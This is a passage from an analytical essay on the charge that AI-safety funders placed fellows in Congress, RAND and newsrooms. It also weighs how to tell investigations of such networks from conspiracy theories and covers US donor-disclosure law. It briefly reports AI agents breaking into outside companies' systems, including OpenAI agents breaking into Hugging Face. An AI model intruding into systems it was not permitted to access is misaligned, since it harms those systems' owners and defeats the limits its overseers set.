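The 2023 extinction statement is mixed evidence for the charge. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. A funded group wrote the statement and collected the names, so the funders were partly responsible for the headlines. But Hinton had spent a decade at Google and hardly needed a grant. Bengio's independence from the funders is less clear, because a nonprofit he launched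 two years later took money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Company heads have motives separate from the donors', including the wish to make their products sound powerful.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their own companies down, according to Pirate Wires. Many effective altruists had joined these companies because they were worried about AI, so the large number of employees is weaker evidence than it may seem that the concern arose independently of the funders. The request is better evidence that the employees were sincere, because many of them owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

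Public alarm rose sharply that September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online. Tenbarge points out that he had reportedly worked there for a few months at most. Still, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the panic to millions of people learning that leading researchers themselves put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, judged that the message was old and that people had only now become scared enough to believe it. AI agents had recently broken into the systems of outside companies, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all called for slower development. Donors had spent a decade funding the arguments that people then used. That funding probably made the alarm louder and better organised, but it had not produced this reaction in earlier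 years.

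## The charge that AI safety funders placed staff in government and newsrooms

Donors who worry about AI have paid for research, advertising and election campaigns. Since 2022 they have also paid the salaries of people who work in Congress, federal agencies and newsrooms. Critics call this infiltration. Most of these people are named on public websites, and their bosses know who pays them. The dispute is about whose interests they serve in these jobs.

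### How a funded placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps specialists in AI and biotechnology get policy jobs, runs the best-known programme. It selects fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests, according to its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. It then trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington works and introduces them to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Most fellows get several offers and choose between them, according to a copy of the programme's terms posted by Opportunity Desk (2025).

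Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists pay of $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. The host gets a full-time specialist for free and agrees on the work with the fellow. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he kept pay well below industry levels to avoid attracting people who would later refuse a government salary.

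Horizon's plan to start people on policy careers seems to work. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. The first job leads to better ones, as clerkships do for conservative lawyers, but someone other than Horizon usually pays the fellows' salaries in those later jobs.

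The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in the federal government. The House of Representatives separately bans private supplements to a member's office budget, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). A staff member whom the office does not pay would normally count as a supplement. The committee makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow rather than help the office, and that give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and the committee only recommends that offices hold them to House rules.

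Horizon doesn't clearly fit this exception. Zwetsloot's main argument for the programme is that government lacks expertise and his fellows can supply it, which sounds more like helping the office than educating the fellow. However, older science fellowships make much the same argument, and neither of the two main press investigations of Horizon reported an objection from an ethics committee.

### Politico's investigation

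In October 2023, as the Senate was working on its first major AI bills, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and two congressional committees. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed meeting between senators and technology executives.

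More than a dozen fellows is a lot for a new programme, but far from a takeover of Washington. The article also implied, with much less evidence, that the fellows were turning Congress's attention from present harms such as bias to far-off catastrophes, to the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic. One Senate office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a committee aide said another had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

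Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Her worry was reasonable, since Altman had asked for licences. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners", which makes it less likely that the fellows were promoting licences for Anthropic's benefit.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on ethical grounds. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is inaccurate because the money came from a charitable funder, though the funder had ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on the company's board.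 Moskovitz said any returns would go to philanthropy.

Stretton's rule does not depend on those ties, since a donor with strong beliefs has policy interests even without owning shares. But the rule would stop AI specialists from working on AI. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board of Congress's ethics office, made a more modest demand for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and there seems to be no good reason to refuse it.

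Zwetsloot replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that complicates the claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the wording. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* advertises the job on effective altruism's opportunities board under "Global catastrophic risks". People who look for work there have often made up their minds about AI already, so Horizon may not need to screen anyone.

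Horizon has been less open about money. Its policy is to refuse donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax records collected by Grantable show that in 2024 Horizon received about $10.9 million through two sponsors of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, so the original donors are unnamed. The records list the purpose of the larger grant, $7.5 million, as "HEALTH". An organisation that supplies staff to Congress should publicly name the donors behind sums like these.

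### The GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, returned to the subject in November 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million given in 2023 by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The paper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows, which makes it hard to describe Horizon as partisan.

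The article's most serious suggestion concerned Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, so they would probably favour the bill. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it, and Banks's office did not answer.

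Nobody has since shown what the fellow did. The fellow might have drafted the bill, found studies for whoever drafted it, or spent the year on something else. An early draft with the fellow's comments would settle the question, as would a colleague's account of who wrote what. Without either, the case rests on the fellow having worked in the office that the bill came from.

Banks also had his own reasons to introduce it. He was a China hawk long before Horizon existed, and national-security hawks tend to favour export controls whatever they think about the risk of human extinction from AI. While the fellow worked there, Banks's office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who agrees with him on very little else, jointly wrote letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. A senator with those views would probably pick a fellow who shared them, so even proof that the fellow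 wrote every line would not show who had influenced whom.

The Examiner's firmer evidence came from Horizon's own publicity. One profile described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as having worked on "supporting export controls", and another described research on such controls at the agency that administers them. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. So some fellows did work on policies that matter to the funders, and Horizon advertised that work. Horizon told the paper that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". A person close to Horizon added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and several have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

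Neither newspaper found a fellow who had disobeyed a host or hidden the connection from one. Unless someone finds such a fellow, "infiltration" is the wrong word for what Horizon does. However, a rich couple still has more say than other citizens over which experts Congress can get for free.

### RAND and the executive order

The funders' influence is easier to see at RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had recently worked in the Biden White House and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. That October he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" due the following week, according to the Examiner. On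 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Matheny's remark is better evidence of influence than anything known about Horizon's fellows, because he claimed the influence himself. But he was a chief executive talking to his own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a footnote to drafting a whole clause. RAND says its rules prevent any funder from affecting its conclusions. The White House may have wanted the same advice from Matheny, a former colleague, regardless of who funded RAND's research.

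RAND's Jeff Alstott came closer to the secrecy that critics allege. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. According to Politico, he told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, described it as "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document "and attribution" off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final, which is a normal reason to hold back a draft but a less convincing one for hiding who wrote it. In September Alstott testified publicly about AI risks to a Senate panel, whose members could have questioned him better if they had known about the proposal.

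RAND was one of several grantees giving advice. Open Philanthropy had also committed $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank where Zwetsloot used to work. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described other new institutes, most of them linked to effective altruism, and reported that at least two funded by Open Philanthropy had been coordinating. A senator who had not seen Weiss-Blatt's funding maps could therefore hear similar warnings from a fellow, a witness and a think tank without realising that one donor had supported all three.

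Politico made a similar charge about Britain, saying that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" efforts to regulate advanced AI there. Rishi Sunak's government had set up an AI taskforce in 2023 and chosen the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. If effective altruists dominated British policy, it was largely because ministers had invited them in, and Parliament could hold those ministers responsible.

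### Why Congress accepts free experts

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended the fellowship by pointing to older programmes, including those of TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Scientific societies that lobby for research budgets pay for many of the Association's fellows, so Stretton's rule would apply to them too. The comparison is only partly fair, because many societies share the cost of the older fellowships and their fellows work on many subjects, whereas one couple's fortune launched Horizon and most of its fellows work on that couple's main concerns.

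In 1974 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on scientific subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995. The six largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), written for an advocacy group critical of corporate influence. That is roughly 350 lobbyists, compared with the 15 fellows the Examiner counted in congressional offices. Fellows have better access than lobbyists, but an office with no specialist has to rely heavily on what lobbyists tell it.

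The shortage has continued through three years of argument about the fellows. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to have a personal aide who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Zwetsloot has said he hopes for a day when programmes like his "are no longer necessary", and Congress could make them unnecessary with a fairly small budget.

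### Reporters on a fellowship

Irwin's article appeared in Transformer, a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Tarbell places fellows in newsrooms, roughly as Horizon does in Congress. They train for three months and then spend nine months at a news organisation, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, and hosts have included TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell pays the fellows, and the host's editors direct them. Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

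A week after its article on Horizon, the Washington Examiner published a second investigation, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It found that Tarbell had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But the stories it listed were about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the electricity that data centres use. These are mostly the present-day harms that critics like Raji accuse effective altruists of ignoring, so the list is weak evidence that donors were paying for stories about extinction.

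The Examiner also did not compare the fellows' work with that of other reporters on the same beat. Journalists write about things that go wrong, and the paper noted that negative headlines attract more readers. Establishing a donor's influence would require showing that fellows write differently from staff reporters in the same newsroom.

Its stronger point was that when newsrooms are shrinking, a donor can increase coverage of a subject by paying the reporters who cover it, without influencing any individual article. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. Tarbell says it maintains a strict separation between donors and editors, but that does not prevent donors from increasing coverage in this way.

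The most awkward episode came that autumn, when NBC published the same fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, also funded Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC added a note disclosing the connection after OpenAI complained privately. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story but did not challenge its facts. The Institute had given $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's funding to date, which is unlikely to have bought much influence. NBC should still have disclosed the connection from the start, and its failure to do so gave OpenAI a fair complaint.

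Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A year later Kessler, a Wall Street Journal columnist, made the charge more crudely in *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias* (2026), writing that the movement was placing journalists "to tell us how artificial intelligence will kill us all". He called this a new blow to the media's credibility and dated the start of the decline in trust to a 1975 comedy sketch.

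Other funders of journalism also have opinions about AI. The Pulitzer Center, which gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI, complained in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that technology companies were pushing "extinction narratives". Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI had doubled its support for a fellowship programme that helps local newsrooms use AI, adding $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits. These newsrooms may find it harder to criticise a company that pays for some of their staff, even though covering OpenAI is not the fellows' job.

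Tarbell has now begun to pay news organisations directly. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for coverage of AI by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a new video podcast from the public broadcaster NPR, and that NPR will receive another $250,000 separately. A programme about AI that depends on a grant has much more to lose if the funder is unhappy than a newsroom with a fellow, whom an editor can send to cover something else.

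## How to tell an investigation of a network from a conspiracy theory

The reporters who traced the grants behind Horizon and Tarbell told much the same story as the bloggers who decoded the Fabians' stained-glass window. In both versions, a few patient people with money or connections quietly get their way. Such stories are sometimes true, so the plot alone is not a good reason to reject one. Philosophers have argued for decades about what to check instead, and several of their answers work well on ideas networks.

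### A plot behind everything

The argument began with Karl Popper's attack on what he called the conspiracy theory of society. People who hold this theory explain a war or a slump by looking for whoever wanted it and had, in Popper's words, "planned and conspired to bring it about". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few succeed, because so little in society turns out as anyone intended. He wanted social scientists to study the results nobody planned. The LSE was a good example of such a result, since the Webbs' school ended up employing both Hayek and Popper himself.

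In *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, the historian Richard Hofstadter (1964) described a way of arguing that he called "paranoid", a word he borrowed from psychiatry but did not mean as a diagnosis. He did not object to people who notice real plots. People who argue in the paranoid style, he explained in the book version of the essay, treat a "vast" conspiracy as "the motive force in historical events". They imagine an enemy who never makes mistakes and is not limited by circumstances, and who starts bank runs and causes depressions, then profits from the misery.

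Hofstadter also noticed that such writers are often careful with facts. John Robison, a Scottish scientist who wrote an exposé of the Illuminati in 1797, seems to have been as accurate as he could until he estimated their influence. Then he gave them a central part in causing the French Revolution. Hofstadter called this the "curious leap in imagination that is always made at some critical point" (quoted in Columbia Magazine).

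When writers on ideas networks go beyond their evidence, they usually do so where Robison did, in estimating influence, because grants and meetings leave records and influence mostly doesn't. Checking footnotes will not catch this error. Nor does a writer's style show whether a claim is true. Hofstadter acknowledged that people can argue for a sound programme in the paranoid style, and someone could write about Leonard Leo's $1.6 billion in that style and still have the figure right.

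### Distrust that has to keep growing

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, tried to find the point at which believing a conspiracy theory becomes unreasonable. He started with "errant data", which an official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, conspiracy theorists pointed to early reports that a federal law-enforcement agency had received a warning, and claimed that none of its staff were in the building at the time. A cover-up would explain both, but Keeley replied that every large investigation has errant data because some of the data are wrong.

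He rejected the usual complaint that nobody can disprove such theories. Neutrinos are hard to detect, but nobody is hiding them from physicists, whereas Richard Nixon tried to mislead the people investigating him. Anyone who had dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have missed a real conspiracy.

Keeley's objection is that believers must distrust more and more people when the proof fails to appear. At first, believers in the Oklahoma theory had to assume only that a few agents and their bosses were lying. When the FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, they had to assume that the FBI was lying too, and then that the reporters were. Eventually believers must distrust almost everyone who could have told them they were wrong, which leaves them little reason to believe anything else.

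ProPublica's search for the owner of TOHE, an obscure company in the Koch network, looked a little like a conspiracy theory at first. The reporters had a loose end and waited more than a year for proof. But they never had to claim that more and more people were lying, because they trusted the tax return that finally identified the owner. By contrast, the story that the Fabians hid their window for thirty years can be true only if a 1911 magazine is a fake.

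Other philosophers think Keeley exaggerated the link between conspiracy theories and distrust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steve Clarke argues that believers can usually confine their distrust to particular people, and Juha Räikkä argues that most conspiracy theories never require broader distrust. They are right that Keeley's test misses small false theories. Someone could wrongly accuse two foundation officers of rigging a grant without doubting the FBI. But Keeley did not claim to have a formula. He listed the typical features of unreasonable theories, such as a sinister secret and an official story to overturn, and admitted that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair had all of them.

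### One theory at a time

Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, argued that Popper had refuted a view hardly anyone holds, that a successful plot lies behind every event. Even people who believe in a world conspiracy of bankers take for granted that the plotters own some banks. Popper's argument therefore gives no reason to think that any particular accusation is false. His advice to social scientists survives this objection, since he was mainly warning them against explaining society by people's intentions.

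According to M R. X. Dentith and Tsapos, most philosophers who work on the subject now share Pigden's view, called particularism, that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Dentith would treat a conspiracy theory like any other explanation, asking how likely it was to begin with, how well it fits the evidence and whether a rival explanation is better. Dentith thinks people usually start with too low a probability because they forget how often conspiracies happen.

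Clarke's test suits journalism especially well. A good theory predicts things that investigators later find, as the Watergate theory did, while supporters of a bad one have to explain away each failed prediction. For example, ProPublica's reporters had identified the likely owner of TOHE before a tax return confirmed it.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam disagrees with the particularists. In his 2019 book *Conspiracy Theories*, he argued that the conspiracy theories people usually have in mind are political propaganda, whose function is to advance a political cause. That fairly describes the memo in the White House that accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families". But propaganda can be accurate. Harry Reid attacked the Kochs to help his party win elections, and he was right that rich people were hiding behind the groups that attacked Democrats. A theory's usefulness to someone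 is a good reason to check whether it is true, but not to reject it without checking.

Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts that certain features of some conspiracy theories justify suspicion, but rejects Cassam's suspicion of the whole class. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?*, complain of a campaign of more than a decade against anyone who generalises about conspiracy theories, and would like philosophers to stop sorting each other into camps.

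### How long a secret lasts

Most people suspect that big conspiracies leak, and Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put numbers on the suspicion. He assumed that all the conspirators try to hide what they are doing, that a single leak exposes them, and that each has the same small chance, p, of leaking in any year. If there are N conspirators, the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is:

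L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and the rest of the formula accumulates that risk over t years. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. His lowest figure, about 4 in a million (0.00000409), came from the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. It gives these results for 25 years:

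| | 1,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak in one year | 0.41% | 33.6% |
| That chance multiplied by 25 | 0.102 | 8.39 |
| Chance of exposure within 25 years | 9.7% | 99.98% |

So 100,000 people could not keep a secret for a generation, but a thousand probably could. But the result for a thousand people depends almost entirely on p. Grimes's highest estimate of p, from a scandal in the FBI's forensic laboratory, is 60 times larger than his lowest and would raise the 9.7% to 99.6%. He got the lowest estimate by counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as conspirators, although far fewer would have known about the programme. He could also use only conspiracies that had failed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for conspiracies whose numbers change, which doesn't affect the figures here.

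The model is little help with ideas networks, because most of what they do is not secret and exposure rarely stops it. Richard Fink published his strategy in a magazine, and Shaw sold his for a penny. Reporters revealed Barre Seid's gift in 2022, but Leo's trust kept the money. The Atlas Network advertises its plan, so the fact that nobody has leaked it in 45 years doesn't show that the network is harmless.

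When these networks hide something, it is usually a donor's name, which very few people need to know. If ten people know it, Grimes's model gives about a 0.1% chance of exposure over 25 years using his low figure, and about 6% using his high one. The model counts much more heavily against theories that require many people to lie, such as the idea that everyone who warns about AI is only pretending to be afraid.

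### A ladder of claims

Accusations against ideas networks usually combine four claims, each harder to prove than the one before. Writers often assert the hardest claim when they have evidence only for the easiest. In the table, A is a funder and B is a group, an official or a journalist.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence that people offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| A paid B | A grant list, tax return, court record or leaked document | B's staff once worked for A |
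| A chose B because they already agreed | B's views before the money arrived, or A's stated reasons for the grant | B agrees with A now |
| A directed B | An instruction, a veto, a draft with A's changes, a penalty for refusing, or an insider's testimony | Similar wording, good timing or a shared funder |
| The outcome depended on it | A similar case without A that turned out differently, or a decision-maker's account of what changed the decision | The outcome pleased A |

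Critics often overlook the possibility that two parties already agreed, but they need to rule it out before claiming that one directed the other. The agreements at George Mason that gave donors seats on hiring committees are evidence of some direction. So is Shahmir Sanni's account of the Tufton Street meetings, though he described allies agreeing on a line rather than a funder giving orders.

A funder can also change an outcome without directing anyone. Donors who keep the right people employed for twenty years may alter a country's laws. A critic who finds no instructions should therefore not call the network's grantees puppets, but can still be right about its influence.

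### Why a shared funder proves little

Suppose one foundation funds 60% of the groups in a large field. If a reporter picks two groups at random, the chance that the foundation funds both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the reporter looks at four groups, perhaps because they signed the same letter, there is an 82% chance that the foundation funds at least two of them. The reporter will usually find a shared funder whether or not the groups coordinated.

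Dentith's approach to evidence can show how much such a discovery should change the reporter's mind. Suppose the reporter starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that this foundation directs both of the first two groups. If it does, it certainly funds both, and if it doesn't, there is still a 36% chance that it funds both. Learning that it funds both should raise the reporter's estimate from 5% to only about 13%.

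An email in which someone tells both groups what to publish would be far more informative. If investigators find such emails in half of all directed campaigns and in 1% of the others, finding one would raise the probability that this campaign was directed from 5% to about 72%.

The more one donor dominates a field, the less an investigator can infer about any two groups in it from their sharing that donor, though the donor's dominance is still worth reporting.

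### *Democracy in Chains*

Nancy MacLean's *Democracy in Chains* (2017) is about James Buchanan, an economist who won a Nobel prize for studying politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. In Buchanan's papers at George Mason University, MacLean found confidential letters from the late 1990s about Charles Koch's gifts to a centre there. She concluded that Buchanan had given Koch the strategy for a "stealth plan" to protect the rich from democratic majorities. She traced the plan's origins to the 1950s, when white Virginians were resisting school desegregation.

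MacLean has strong evidence that Koch paid for Buchanan's work, but there is also strong evidence that the two men already agreed, since Buchanan was arguing for limits on government long before Koch's gifts. She also found that in the 1970s, while planning a network of like-minded scholars and donors, Buchanan wrote that "conspiratorial secrecy is at all times essential", which gives her suspicions some basis.

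It is much less clear that Koch followed a plan of Buchanan's. The same letters show that Buchanan lost a quarrel over the political use of the centre, and an architect of the whole strategy would presumably have had more say. MacLean's evidence that outcomes depended on him is weaker still. She says he played an important part in shaping Chile's 1980 constitution after visiting the country that May, but Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had set up a commission to work on a new constitution in 1973.

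In July 2017 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Steven Teles, who did not share Buchanan's politics, wrote in Vox that MacLean's book was a conspiracy theory. They argued that Buchanan mattered much less to the Koch network than she believed, and that left-wing readers who accepted her account would misunderstand their opponents. Teles had made a similar point about the Federalist Society's supposed "diabolical competence".

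Other critics found quotations that MacLean had cut misleadingly. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen had written that weaker checks and balances would make both a very good outcome and a very bad one more likely, but she quoted only the part about the good outcome.

MacLean stood by her work in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* and complained that many of her critics had Koch funding that they did not mention. Some did have undisclosed Koch funding, and readers deserved to know about it. But a professor with a Koch grant can still check a quotation, and her explanation did not easily fit Farrell and Teles. She had answered criticism of her evidence with a claim about her critics' funding, which is the kind of reasoning they were objecting to.

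### The Stanford Review's "premeditated effort"

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's investigation on 29 October 2026. It alleges that effective altruists exploited three events to win support for a slowdown in AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A week after the companies disclosed the break-in, employees of AI companies published an open letter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

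The evidence about the letter concerns two nonprofits that helped to organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI:

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016.
- Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.
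- Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute. He gave money to a political committee financed mostly by Public First, whose main funder is Anthropic.
- Encode AI's supporters include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Hedley probably shares effective altruists' worries about AI, given his eleven years around the movement. Several other links are weaker than they look. The Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, so Longview received its money well before Hedley arrived. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it would be an odd place to train people to advocate a slowdown. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was not for federal elections, so it should not have reached the committee that Adler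 supported.

None of this is evidence that anyone directed the campaign. To show that it was "premeditated", Wang would need evidence of a plan made before the companies disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and links between people and funders don't show that. Wang notes that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic is among the top contributors to both members. They may well have had drafts ready, since Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one. But legislators often hold a bill until the news makes people care about it.

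The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, because society "may need the option to buy time". That is milder than a call for the government to slow AI down, which is how both Wang and Pirate Wires describe the letter. The letter's 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is unlikely to have relied on two small nonprofits for his opinion.

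Somebody organised the letter, since a thousand people signed the same text. Wang could have written an accurate and still newsworthy story by reporting that people with long ties to effective altruism helped AI employees publish it, and that one of the movement's funders supported one of the nonprofits.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) made a similar case about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He wrote that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he timed his exit with the movement's help. This history matters because, in the popular account, Coxon took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. But Goertzel concedes that the alarm "seems heartfelt". Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his shares vested, which makes it less likely that he was following someone else's plan.

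Wang's method could be used just as easily against the Stanford Review. Peter Thiel co-founded the paper and was an early backer of OpenAI, so a hostile writer could present the investigation as the AI industry defending itself. That would be unfair for the same reasons. Williams, who thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI industry, relies on similar ties. Since such ties fit both stories, they aren't evidence for one over the other.

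### "A very ingenious conspiracy theory"

People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a documented charge as a conspiracy theory. Pigden gives an example from the *Spycatcher* trial in Australia, in which the British government tried to stop a former intelligence officer from publishing his memoirs. Malcolm Turnbull, the opposing lawyer, suggested that the government had earlier let a friendly conservative writer publish similar secrets so that a left-wing journalist wouldn't publish them first. Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's most senior civil servant, answered, "It is a very ingenious conspiracy theory and it is quite untrue." Pigden thinks, based on later evidence, that Turnbull was probably right.

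Tony Blair called the claim that the Iraq war was about oil a conspiracy theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether or not Blair was right about the war, the label was not an argument against the claim. It discredits accusers by associating them with people who believe in the Illuminati.

Defenders of ideas networks can use the distinction between an investigation and a conspiracy theory to answer only the most extreme version of an accusation, as the Kochs' defenders did when they complained about the "Kochtopus" label. An AI safety campaigner can truthfully deny that donors invented the public's fear of AI and still have a duty to tell voters who Public First Action's donors are.

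Farrell and Teles had good reasons for their verdict on MacLean's book, but there was still reason to worry about Koch's money at George Mason. Nine months after their article, the university released its agreements with donors, which justified that concern.

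## Donor disclosure law and transparency ratings

American law lets Public First Action keep its donors' names secret. Politicians who want to force such groups to name their donors must address an argument that the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation for Black Americans, used to win a Supreme Court case in 1958. A Koch-backed charity won with the same argument in 2021, and the argument helped an anti-abortion group and two environmental groups in 2026.

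### From the NAACP to *Citizens United*

In the 1950s, Alabama's attorney general wanted to drive the NAACP out of the state and demanded its membership lists. Members who had been publicly identified before had lost jobs or faced threats of violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects people's freedom to join together for a cause, and that forcing a group to name its members can restrict that freedom as effectively as more direct measures.

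The Court has been more willing to uphold disclosure requirements in elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it upheld a federal law that made candidates and political committees name their contributors. It reasoned that disclosure helps voters judge candidates, discourages corruption, and makes contribution limits enforceable. A small party could still win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that its donors would face threats or harassment, as the Socialist Workers Party did in 1982.

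*Citizens United* (2010) allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited money on elections. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclosure rules for election advertisements, reasoning that voters can weigh a message better if they know who is behind it. But much of the money that followed was spent through nonprofits, and voters learned the nonprofit's name but not who its donors were.

### The *Bonta* case

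California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general a copy of Schedule B, the part of the federal tax return that lists major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state wanted the forms to investigate fraud and was supposed to keep them confidential. Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian legal group, had always withheld the names. When California threatened them with fines, both sued.

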